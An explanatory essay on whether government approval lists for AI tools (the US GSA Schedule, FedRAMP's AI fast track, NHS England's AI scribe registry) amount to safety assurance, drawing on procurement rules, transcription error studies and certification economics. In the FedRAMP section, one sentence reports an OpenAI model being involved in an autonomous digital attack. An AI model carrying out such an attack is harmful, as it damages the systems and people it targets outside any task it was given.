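# Do government approval lists for AI come to serve as safety certificates?

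## What an approval list is, and how eligibility differs from assurance

An approval list, which officials sometimes call a whitelist, is a register of products or vendors that public bodies may buy or subsidise. Governments keep these lists so that hospitals, schools and councils don't each have to run the same checks on the same suppliers. They had lists for medicines, cloud software and ordinary contractors before they made any for AI. In Canada, Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* took effect in April 2025 and covers AI scribes, tools that record a consultation and draft the medical note. In January 2026, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* announced a national registry of 19 suppliers of similar tools.

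Being on an approval list makes a product eligible for public purchase or subsidy, regardless of what anyone checked before listing it. A buyer or patient may take the listing as assurance that the product works and will do no harm.

In a hypothetical West Yorkshire town, social workers spend their evenings typing up home visits. The council wants an AI transcription tool to record each visit and draft the case note. Its procurement officer, who has a fortnight, a budget and no engineer, picks one of twenty such tools on an official list. What does she know about it from the listing alone?

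That depends on what the keepers of the list asked before they admitted the tool. They might have asked any of five questions.

1. Is the vendor lawful and solvent? The company exists, obeys the law and will probably still be trading next year.
2. Is the price acceptable? The town will not pay far more than its neighbours do.
3. Is data protected? Recordings of a family's worst week stay encrypted, and only the right people can open them.
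4. Does the product do what the vendor claims? If the brochure promises an accurate transcript, the transcript is accurate.
5. Is it safe in this use? Social workers in this town can act on its notes, with the amount of checking they really do, and nobody comes to harm.

An official can assess a vendor's standing, prices and data protection largely from paperwork, without running the tool. These checks reveal little about the tool's performance or safety. A firm can keep clean accounts, charge a fair price and encrypt every recording while its tool turns "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that". Well-run companies may on average write better software, so the paperwork could be indirect evidence of the product's quality, but it can't replace a test.

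The "responsibility" check that US federal buyers make on vendors shows how eligibility differs from assurance. *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, while price and qualifications are attributes of the bid. An officer may not award a contract without first finding the vendor responsible, based on seven criteria: adequate money, the ability to meet the schedule, a satisfactory performance record, integrity and business ethics, the necessary organisation and experience, the necessary equipment and facilities, and being otherwise qualified. The performance record is the criterion closest to the product, but it concerns how the firm carried out earlier contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.104-1 General standards*, an officer generally cannot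 fail a vendor solely because it has no relevant history, so a start-up with a new tool can pass. This suits the rule's purpose, which is to keep public money away from firms that cannot or will not deliver.

### Why AI widens the gap

The difference between eligibility and assurance hardly matters for office chairs. A chair that held up in one office will hold up in the next, the model delivered is the model listed, and the buyer can test it by sitting on it. An AI transcription tool may work well in one office and poorly in another, the version delivered may differ from the version listed, and the buyer can't check it as easily.

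How well a speech recogniser works depends on who is talking and where. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports a test of an open-source recogniser on thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man was recorded in conversation in a quiet room, through a microphone worn at the neck, and the recordings were cut into single-speaker extracts of about five minutes. Errors made up around 10% of the transcripts, and the recogniser got the word "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16. The best systems on a popular public leaderboard have an error rate of about 4.4%, but that figure comes from different recordings and a different way of counting errors, so the two can't be compared directly. Neither figure measures how well a recogniser would work on the officer's home visits, with a television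 on and people talking over each other. The paper lists background noise, overlapping speech and distance from the microphone among the things that make recognition worse. The 10% figure also comes from only thirteen speakers and one system, so it does not transfer to a listed product. Harrington and colleagues themselves say that an evaluation applies only to the data and the system used in it.

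The model can also change after the listing. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that when another company hosts a tool's language model, that company can update or replace it without any change to the buyer's own system. Earlier validation may then no longer hold. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini audited four models for bias in September 2025, using a mock investment task in which the founders of a start-up differed only in name and university, and repeated the audit a year later. By then, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used to access it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth.

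Every model still favoured elite graduates in every round, so the old audit remained a fair guide to the direction of the bias but a poor one to its size. Facchini calls a change behind an unchanged name "version drift", and the replacement or removal of a model "product drift". Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they can edit at will. A list reviewed once a year could easily still include a tool whose underlying model no longer exists.

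The evidence for faster change is thinner. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code that passed every test with one of Anthropic's models, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day under the same model name. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure. But language models' output also varies from run to run, and one pair of runs is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

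A buyer can judge a chair from a demonstration, but could easily miss an AI scribe's errors in one. Harrington and colleagues found that 26.5% of the wrongly substituted words in their transcripts fitted the sentence and sounded like what the speaker had said, yet changed the meaning. A buyer watching a sales demonstration would have no reason to question these words. The Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), examined notes that the 20 approved scribe systems had produced from two simulated consultations. Notes from 17 systems missed key details of the patients' mental health in at least one consultation, but only six systems had this problem in both. The other eleven had it in only one, so a buyer who saw a single demonstration might well have seen the one without the problem.

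Some faults can be found only by comparing many outputs. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes research finding that Gemma, a Google model, played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes, though each summary might read perfectly well on its own.

Defenders of these tools reply that a professional reads every note before it counts. JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, reports Canadian doctors saying that AI scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the output. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the reader has to be assessed along with the tool. Harrington and colleagues are less confident about the reader. In a pilot study that Harrington ran with another colleague, fewer than half of the participants corrected the wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was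 good. The three researchers, all trained in phonetics, missed several errors in their own first rounds of review. The safety of the town's tool therefore depends partly on how carefully a social worker reads its notes in the evening, which the officials who keep the list cannot know.

### Words for different kinds of checking

An approval list does not fit neatly into the precise vocabulary of product testing and certification. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the international standard for that vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Those requirements can be anything someone has stated, such as a password policy or an error rate, so readers need to know the requirements to understand what a successful assessment shows.

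The standard then classifies statements of conformity by who makes them. A supplier's statement about its own product is a declaration, and a statement by an independent body with no interest in using the product is certification. A "second party" is someone with a user's interest in the product, and the standard's examples include centralised government procurement organisations. The standard notes that it has no term for a second party's statement. A government buyer that checks products and publishes the names of those that passed is making this kind of statement, so readers have to use another word for it, and the closest is "certified".

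A supplier's own declaration that it meets the requirements, with or without evidence, is commonly called self-certification. The term is contradictory under ISO's definitions, because certification has to come from outside the supplier. NHS England still calls its list of AI scribes the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*.

Real certification can also mislead a buyer who does not check what the certifier examined. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, notes that people mostly associate certification with standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001. Another such standard, ISO/IEC 27001, covers the management of information security. A vendor that holds that certificate has given the town a good answer on data protection, but the certifier may never have seen a transcript.

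The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, which for AI means its trustworthiness. It advises organisations to choose assurance techniques according to the context of use. For a buyer, the useful meaning is narrower: evidence, from someone able to judge, that a particular version of a product is safe and reliable enough for a particular use. The evidence has to be this specific because models change between versions, and accents, rooms and readers vary between uses.

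RTAU (2021), a UK government unit for responsible technology, distinguishes two kinds of assurance, and the difference affects who can supply such evidence. Compliance assurance compares a product, process or person with an established standard. Risk assurance is more open-ended, because someone has to judge which harms to look for. Data protection suits compliance assurance, so a central body can check it once for everyone. Safety in the town's own use needs risk assurance, and much of the information needed for that judgement is local.

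Endorsement is a statement, or an impression given, that an authority recommends a product. An authority can give that impression while denying that it endorses anything. In a press release, NHS England described tools as "being backed by the NHS" and urged health organisations to take advantage of the registry. But in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for buyers, NHS England says it "does not endorse any of the suppliers" on the registry. According to the registry's page, local organisations are responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A manager who saw only the headline would come away with a different idea of what NHS England had vouched for than one who read the guidance.

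### Three claims to test

The worry about approval lists contains three separate claims, and each could turn out false while the others hold.

One claim is that approval lists check little for safety. Entry rules, scoring sheets, and audits of how assessors used them are enough to settle most of this question. The claim is false for any list whose operators have each product independently tested in its intended use, set a pass mark, and repeat the test when the product changes. Audits are better evidence than entry rules because assessors may not enforce a written requirement.

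Another claim is that readers infer safety from a listing anyway. An experiment can test this by showing people the same product with and without an official listing and asking how safe they think it is. Surveys and interviews can establish what buyers believe the list's keepers checked. If the listing does not change the safety ratings, or if buyers can describe the checks correctly, the claim is wrong. Theory can help explain when the inference is justified. A listing can be real evidence of safety if mainly good products get through, but it is bad evidence if a lax scheme attracts the vendors who most need the label.

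The last claim, that readers then check less and harm follows, is the hardest to establish. A list is meant to spare buyers duplicate work, so checking less is not a fault in itself. It becomes over-reliance when a buyer checks less than it should because the product is listed, typically by dropping a check that nobody else has made. Light checking also doesn't prove that a list caused it, since councils short of expertise might check lightly anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers with experience of AI across 17 local authorities, along with senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that the institute found councils' evaluations concentrated on efficiency and not on the people receiving care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing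 new risks to people* reports that it called current approaches "limited and light-touch". LGA's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide from the association of English and Welsh councils, says that staff need more support to question AI companies properly.

Confirming over-reliance would require comparing the checks run by similar buyers of listed and unlisted products, or by the same buyers before and after a list appeared. Showing harm would also require comparing how often listed and unlisted products fail in service. If buyers test listed tools as thoroughly as any others, or test them less but have no more failures, the claim that over-reliance causes harm is wrong. Case reports of a listed product that went wrong can show how the harm happened, but not how often it happens.

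AI approval lists are too new to have produced much field data of this sort. Formularies and FedRAMP have longer records. A formulary is a list of the medicines that a hospital, insurer or health service will supply or pay for. FedRAMP is the US federal programme that reviews the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the review.

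## What current AI approval lists require for entry

Reading the entry rules is the quickest way to test the claim that approval lists involve little safety checking. The rules set out what a vendor must submit before an official adds its product to the list, though officials may enforce them loosely or check more than they require.

### The US Multiple Award Schedule

The Multiple Award Schedule is a long-term federal contract through which US agencies buy commercial goods and services on terms vendors have already accepted. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs it. Without it, an agency would ordinarily spend months negotiating its own terms for an AI product, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

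A vendor joins by submitting an offer, which a GSA contracting officer accepts or rejects. GSA's *SCP-FSS-001 Instructions Applicable to All Offerors* (2026), issued in draft for September 2026, sets out the general rules for these offers. The company must register as a government supplier, complete about four hours of free training, assess its own readiness and normally supply two years of financial statements. GSA also uses government sources and commercial risk-checking tools to investigate who owns and controls the company and where its products come from, and it can drop an offer because of what it finds. This review is meant to catch links to prohibited companies and other weak points in the supply chain, so a chatbot that invents case law could pass it.

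The technical proposal is the closest thing to a product check. In it, a vendor of products describes its corporate experience, past performance and quality control. To show past performance, the vendor cites three official assessments of its earlier federal work or submits questionnaires completed by three customers. For quality control, it writes one narrative covering all the products it offers. The prompts cover its internal review procedures, the people responsible, its subcontractors, and how it handles problems, urgent orders and work for several agencies at once. An AI company could answer every prompt truthfully without mentioning how often its model is wrong. GSA does require an offer to be "technically acceptable", but the general rules set no test or error rate for meeting that requirement.

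The contracting officer checks price more strictly and must find the offered prices fair and reasonable. If the data GSA already holds isn't enough, the officer can ask for invoices or earlier contracts.

Certain firms less than two years old may substitute the record of their executives and key staff for a corporate track record. Existing contractors with satisfactory performance and enough sales can leave out the financial statements and the accounts of their experience and past performance. GSA can cancel a contract if the vendor breaks its terms, which include a minimum level of sales, and the vendor then generally has to wait 24 months before applying to the Schedule again.

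GSA adds instructions for particular product categories, and these could require more of an AI vendor than the general rules do. The draft also came a year after the best-known AI listings, so it can explain how the Schedule works but can't establish how GSA handled any particular chatbot.

GSA made those listings on 5 August 2025, adding Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. In its announcement, GSA described a place on the Schedule as "a trusted path into the federal marketplace" for AI companies. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's acquisition service, said the agency was "focused on models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". GSA named no test, score or minimum standard for any of these qualities, so his statement doesn't show that the agency measured them.

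Journalists mostly called the three companies "approved" vendors, as RTÉ's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic approved for federal AI vendor list* did. MeriTalk, a trade publication, described the Schedule's vendors as "pre-approved". Both descriptions are fair, since GSA had approved the products for purchase. Two other reports went further than GSA had. GSA's announcement invited more companies to apply, saying that it "welcomes all approved AI providers who are committed to responsible use". One of the two reports, Reuters' *US agency approves OpenAI, Google, Anthropic for federal AI vendor list* (2025), turned this invitation into a statement by GSA that approved providers "are committed to responsible use and compliance with federal standards", which reads like a finding about the companies already on the list.

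Mexico Business News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Become Official US Federal AI Vendors* (2025) reported that GSA had cited specific quality and reliability criteria to justify its choice. It supported this with Gruenbaum's remark about what GSA was focused on. Within a day, the article had turned a stated preference into an entry criterion. A few articles can't show how common this misreading is, or whether any federal buyer shared it.

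There is some evidence that GSA examined the products rather than relying on paperwork alone. CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025) reported that GSA officials said they had vetted the systems for performance and security. But the claim is second-hand, and GSA described no such vetting in its own announcement. A buyer would need to know which tasks the officials set, which version of each model they used and what result would have led them to reject it.

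The security half of the claim also needs qualification. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought accreditation under FedRAMP, the government's standard security review, and had been offering their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited. Neither had yet finished that review for its own services, though GSA may have checked their security in some other way.

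The Schedule gave agencies a very good price. A week after the listing, GSA (2025) announced that each participating agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1, a price that any buyer can judge to be reasonable without help.

Anthropic's later removal from the Schedule and its return did not result from a product test either. GSA removed the company on 27 February 2026, citing President Trump's directive that agencies stop using its technology. A federal court paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA (2026) then restored Anthropic's technology to its earlier status. These changes in status are therefore not evidence that Claude became less safe or safer.

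GSA's later contract clause on purchases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, comes closer to assurance than its general entry rules do. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule the following month, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, and that the models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its output worse.

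The reporting duty is the most useful part because it covers changes like those Facchini found behind an unchanged model name, which no entry check can catch. However, it depends on the contractor noticing the change and judging it to be material. The right to run assessments could prove more useful, but so far it is only a right. According to Will, the clause lets the government decide what to assess and does not make a passing result a condition of being listed.

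### FedRAMP's fast track for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of its queue for security review. The fast track is for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service must meet all five of the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published:

- It has the features a large organisation needs to manage its users, such as single sign-on, automatic set-up of accounts, access rights that depend on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
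- The provider guarantees to keep customer data separate and protected. Whatever a model learns from that data stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five major agencies want it, or the council of federal chief information officers has recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
- It can meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, a faster version of the security review, within two months.

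These are sensible requirements for a service that thousands of officials will log in to. Most concern security and administration, the third measures demand, and none concerns whether the chatbot's answers are right.

The fourth criterion also links the two American lists, because being on the Schedule helps a chatbot reach the front of FedRAMP's queue. A FedRAMP authorisation adds a good deal to a Schedule listing on data security, but neither covers the quality of the chatbot's answers. A buyer may later see both beside the same name, where they can look like two independent assessments of the product.

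The first service on the fast track was ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations. FedRAMP recorded that the service had the chief information officers' recommendation and demand from more than five major agencies, and that OpenAI planned to complete authorisation at 20x's "Low" level by early November. Agencies could find ChatGPT on the Schedule about three months before OpenAI expected to finish that review. This broke no rule, because a Schedule listing has never meant that a product has passed FedRAMP, although a reader of the August headlines could easily have assumed that it did.

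FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (January 2024) would have required each AI vendor to report its model's score on at least one benchmark, a standard set of test questions. FedRAMP intended to set the threshold at the top quarter of the benchmark's public leaderboard. For chatbots, the draft suggested benchmarks for common-sense reasoning, sentence completion, reading comprehension and programming. It listed one of them, HumanEval, as a test of scientific reasoning, though HumanEval consists of programming problems. The draft let applicants vouch for their own eligibility and made an independent assessor's statement optional.

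Those scores would have been of little use for judging safety in any particular office. A model that completes sentences well can still leave a patient's medication out of a summary. FedRAMP acknowledged in the draft that the benchmarks were only for deciding which services could move ahead of others in the queue, and that agencies had to judge whether a service performed well enough for their needs.

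FedRAMP dropped even this modest threshold. It received over 200 comments on the draft, and in the final version of June 2024 it replaced benchmarks with model cards, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). A model card describes what an AI system is for and where its limits lie. There is a decent case for the switch, since a buyer choosing a tool to summarise benefit claims may learn more from a frank account of a model's weaknesses than from its rank on a reading test. But the developer usually writes the card, and a card has no pass mark, so a service with serious limitations can meet the requirement by stating them. The five criteria of 2025 include neither benchmarks nor model cards.

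The 2024 draft also contains the clearest disclaimer attached to any of these lists. FedRAMP explained that its authorisation process considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data in a system, and that it "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality". The disclaimer covered all FedRAMP authorisations, not only those for AI. A FedRAMP authorisation is therefore not proof that a chatbot gives reliable answers.

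Officials were less consistent when they promoted the fast track. In GSA's announcement, Thomas Shedd, who ran the agency's technology services, said that agencies would get technologies "vetted using FedRAMP's security standards", which is accurate because it specifies the kind of vetting. In the same announcement, Gruenbaum called the reviews a critical step in getting "trusted AI tools" to agencies, but did not say what the tools could be trusted to do.

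FedRAMP's security checks go beyond a vendor's promise to keep data safe. Under the 2024 draft, independent assessors examine a cloud service when it first applies and again at intervals. The newer 20x process relies on automated security checks, and GSA's deputy administrator said that it cut the wait from months to a few weeks while giving a deeper view of a company's security choices. By November 2026 Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, had become the first company to complete the full 20x process at "Class C", the level closest to the old "moderate" one (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). The programme now calls the result a certification, which a hurried buyer could take to cover much more than security.

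FedRAMP authorises a cloud service, and the models inside it can change. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. The models did not exist when the service joined the fast track. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that their release for government use came weeks after one of the company's advanced models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. The service's authorisation covers data security, so an agency would have to find out separately whether the new models behaved well.

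### England's registry of AI scribes

Suppliers applying to NHS England's registry of AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, must document their product much more fully than the general rules of the Schedule require. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice that opened the registry to applications, requires suppliers to register their tool with the medicines and devices regulator as a Class 1 medical device and show how they monitor it for problems once it is in use. They must complete the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's standard questionnaire for digital products, and attach the certificates it calls for. They must submit a separate document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias, and on how they control the model. They must also give evidence, such as a case study, that the tool has brought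 benefits in the NHS.

GSA forbids vendors to include brochures or other marketing material in their offers, while NHS England requires demonstration videos. Suppliers record a video of up to three minutes for each capability they claim, using anonymised data. They also submit a price list and a signed declaration about what the product can do.

The National Commercial and Procurement Hub, which handles the applications, carries out what the notice calls "preliminary completion checks". It looks for errors and missing documents, reviews the videos, and gives the supplier feedback by letter and telephone. A supplier that fails can try again. The Hub aims to review each new application within two weeks. The notice mentions no minimum accuracy, and the Hub's staff never have to run a tool on a consultation of their own choosing.

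The videos suppliers submit are weak evidence of reliability. A supplier whose tool did well in one consultation and badly in the next, as many of Ontario's approved scribes did, could record both and submit the good one, or keep recording until the note came out right. The three-minute video would still accurately show that the tool can do the task, but not how often it fails.

The medical device requirement may also sound stronger than it is. Class 1 is the lowest-risk class, and British manufacturers declare their own conformity for most Class 1 devices before registering with the regulator. Registration doesn't mean that the regulator has tried the tool. It does put legal duties on the supplier, including monitoring the product after sale, and a supplier that lies risks more than losing its place on a list.

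The registry gathers evidence on all five of the town's questions, including the two about performance and safety, but suppliers provide the evidence and the Hub mainly checks that they have submitted it. In the notice, NHS England described the registry as a place where suppliers can "self-declare compliance".

The best argument for this arrangement is that the Hub keeps suppliers' documents and shares them with NHS buyers, who would otherwise have to ask each company for them. A hospital with a clinical safety team could compare several suppliers' accuracy documents and spend its time testing the best two, which would improve local assurance. NHS England also expects general practices to use the registry in their own checks, but a small practice has far fewer people to read the documents, which makes it tempting to accept a supplier just because it is listed.

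The registry has grown quickly, from 19 suppliers originally to 30 on 8 October 2026. Twelve were new, and one of the original suppliers, Optum (EMIS), was no longer listed. NHS England's page gives no reason, so a hospital that had bought from the company could not tell from the list whether something had gone wrong or the company had merely withdrawn. The entries are mostly company names, with no version numbers. Suppliers are responsible for telling the Hub when their systems change and for sending in new videos.

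NHS England described the registry more favourably to the public in its January press release, which said that it "requires suppliers to comply with standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection". This is consistent with the notice, because the NHS can require suppliers to comply and still take their word that they do, but most readers would assume that someone checks. The release also said that the tools "accurately generate" transcriptions and summaries, though none of the registry's published entry conditions sets a level of accuracy.

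To support the launch, the release cited a study that Great Ormond Street Hospital's innovation unit had led at nine NHS sites in London, covering more than 17,000 patient encounters. With an AI scribe, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. These large effects are good reasons for a hospital to want a scribe, but they measure time, and the release gives no figure for errors in the notes. The study also assessed "an AI-scribing tool", while the release urged hospitals towards 19 suppliers, so one scribe's time savings are not evidence that the others are accurate.

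### Subsidy lists and the Pentagon's marketplace

Some governments use approval lists to decide which purchases by private firms they will subsidise. Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant helps smaller companies pay for digital tools from a list of "pre-approved" solutions. Japan's subsidy for digital and AI tools covers products that vendors have registered with the scheme in advance. The buyers are often shops and small manufacturers, which are less able than a federal agency to test software themselves. A shopkeeper can't tell from the word "pre-approved" whether an official tried the product or only checked that the vendor's forms were in order.

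The Pentagon's Tradewinds marketplace uses a more exact term, "awardable", which describes what a buyer is allowed to do. Vendors of AI and data products submit a short pitch video, and if assessors accept it, a defence buyer can negotiate a contract without running a new competition. Vendors nonetheless announce their awardable status in press releases, where a customer outside defence may mistake it for a prize.

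The officer in West Yorkshire would get rather different answers to her five questions from the three lists with the fullest entry conditions:

| Question | Multiple Award Schedule (general rules, 2026 draft) | FedRAMP's AI fast track (2025 criteria) | NHS registry of AI scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the vendor lawful and solvent? | Yes. GSA reviews finances, past performance, ownership and supply chain. | Indirectly, because the service must be on the Schedule. | Partly. The supplier shows experience in healthcare and signs a declaration. |
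| Is the price acceptable? | Yes. A contracting officer must find it fair and reasonable. | Indirectly, through the Schedule. | The supplier provides prices, and local buyers judge them. |
| Is data protected? | No general security review of the product. The AI clause adds contractual duties. | Yes. The provider gives guarantees and must then pass a security review. | The supplier completes the NHS questionnaire and attaches certificates. |
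| Does the product do what the vendor claims? | The vendor describes its quality control. The general rules include no product test. | Only for features such as single sign-on. Agencies judge the quality of the answers. | The supplier sends videos, a document on accuracy and evidence of benefit. The Hub reviews the videos. |
| Is it safe in this use? | No entry check in the general rules. The AI clause lets the government test later. | No. Agencies decide. | The supplier provides safety paperwork. Local organisations decide. |

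## Theory: when a listing is evidence of safety

The officer in West Yorkshire has found a transcription tool on an official list and has to decide how much that should reassure her. She can work this out with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, if she knows how often safe and unsafe tools get onto the list. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 tools on the market are safe enough for her council's use. She assumes that the keepers of the list admit 90% of the safe tools and 30% of the unsafe ones. That would put 63 safe tools and 9 unsafe ones on the list, so the chance that a listed tool is safe would be:

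(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 87.5%

Now suppose the keepers looked only at accounts, prices and encryption, and that none of these is related to safety. Safe and unsafe tools then get in at the same rate, so a listed tool is 70% likely to be safe, the same as any other tool. Out of 100 purchases from the list, 30 are unsafe, rather than the 12.5 she expected.

The difference comes from the ratio between the two admission rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. She assumed a ratio of 3, but the true ratio was 1. The list's overall strictness doesn't matter. Keepers who reject nine in ten vendors for bad accounts learn nothing about safety if bad accounts are equally common among vendors of safe and unsafe tools.

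The ratio can also fall below 1. A vendor with a poor tool has more to gain from an official label than a vendor with a good one, which can win customers with trial results and references. If 50% of unsafe vendors seek a listing and only 40% of safe ones do, and the keepers admit every applicant, the chance that a listed tool is safe falls to 65%. This adverse selection may have happened with website privacy seals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence that sites with one such seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

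A moderately good test outweighs this adverse selection. If unsafe vendors still apply more often, but the list's keepers pass 90% of safe applicants and 30% of unsafe ones, a listed tool is 85% likely to be safe. If they pass 90% and 72%, the screening exactly cancels out the adverse selection, and a listing is no evidence of safety.

Testing cannot keep every unsafe system off an approval list. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a certifier that measures the risk of an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, with some random error, so even an honest certifier approves some unsafe agents. The certifier can require more confidence before approving an agent, which amounts to a stricter standard, but *Delegation Rights* still recommends monitoring, liability and suspension rules after certification.

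### From a wrong belief to fewer checks

The officer's mistake does no harm if she tests the tool anyway. Suppose a buyer's own trial catches 60% of unsafe tools and never rejects a safe one. If the buyers of all 100 listed tools run the trial, they reject 18 of the 30 unsafe ones and the other 12 go into use. If half the buyers skip it, 15 unsafe tools are tested and 6 of them pass. The other 15 are used without a trial, so 21 unsafe tools go into use.

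Given what she believes, she may reasonably skip the trial, even though it is the one check that would have protected her council. Suppose a trial costs £1,000 and an unsafe tool does £10,000 of damage. If the true risk is 30%, the trial prevents £1,800 of damage on average and is worth running. At the 12.5% she believes in, it prevents only £750, which is less than it costs.

Economists have studied several reasons why a label might deserve less trust than it gets, or why people might act on it without trusting it.

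### What a vendor shows by qualifying

Meeting a requirement can be evidence of quality even when the requirement has nothing to do with quality. Spence (1973) explained how in *Job Market Signaling*, with an example in which employers can't see how able an applicant is and look at education instead. Some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. Education adds nothing to their output, but it takes the less able workers twice as much effort.

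Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Each unit costs an able worker 0.5, so she studies, because that leaves her with 1.25 instead of 1. Each unit costs a less able worker 1, so she doesn't study, because that would leave her with only 0.5. Employers who believe that educated workers are better are therefore right, even though the workers learned nothing useful at school.

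This works only because education is harder for one group than for the other. If a requirement is equally easy for both, employers can't use it to tell them apart, but it may persist anyway. If half the workers in the example belonged to each group, employers could require 0.4 units of education and pay everyone who had it the average output, 1.5. All the workers would comply, because employers would assume that anyone without it belonged to the less able group. Spence concluded that job requirements can be stable while conveying no information.

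The cost of a signal can also depend on one ability and not another, as Spence pointed out in a footnote. A company with good security engineers can pass a security review more easily, so passing is evidence about its security. It is evidence about the accuracy of transcripts only if companies that are good at security also tend to make accurate transcribers. The training that GSA requires of Schedule vendors takes four hours for good and bad vendors alike, so a buyer learns almost nothing about a vendor from the fact that it completed the training.

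In Spence's model, employers eventually correct their false beliefs because they see how much their recruits produce. A council gets much poorer feedback, because many of the wrong words that Harrington and colleagues found made sense in context. A bad tool could therefore look fine for a long time. Spence also described employers who never hire from some group and so never get the data that would change their minds. A council that buys only from the list likewise can't find out whether the unlisted tools were any worse.

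### Why certifiers publish so little

An approval list usually shows buyers only that a product was approved. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

The reason is that sellers pay to avoid suspicion. If products are worth anything from £0 to £100, spread evenly, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth nothing, a certifier that passes every product makes each one worth the average, £50, to a buyer. It can charge sellers nearly that much. The seller of a £90 product would prefer a more precise grade, but there is no other certifier. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

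Sellers may also favour coarse labels. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate when sellers choose the test themselves, and that raising the standard could improve matters. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two labels on American appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a low-energy standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy consumption and expected running cost.

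Lizzeri's result applies less directly to governments, which don't aim to maximise their profits from fees. It also takes quality as fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that where producers can invest in quality, the certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to do so. The result still applies to government lists in one respect, which is that a yes/no answer hides differences. A scribe that barely qualified looks the same on the list as one that qualified easily, unless the list's keepers also share their evidence, as the NHS's Hub does with suppliers' documents.

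### Following other buyers

Once a few councils have bought a listed tool, others may copy them. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) showed how copying can lead to bad choices, using an example of 100 diners and two restaurants. Everyone starts out knowing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each diner then gets a private tip. The tips are all equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B.

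The one diner with a tip for A happens to arrive first and goes in. The next diner infers that tip from the choice. It cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

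Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often people settle on the wrong choice this way. If each person's private information is right 75% of the time, and nobody has any other reason to prefer one option, the crowd ends up wrong about 19% of the time. They also found that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies that choice.

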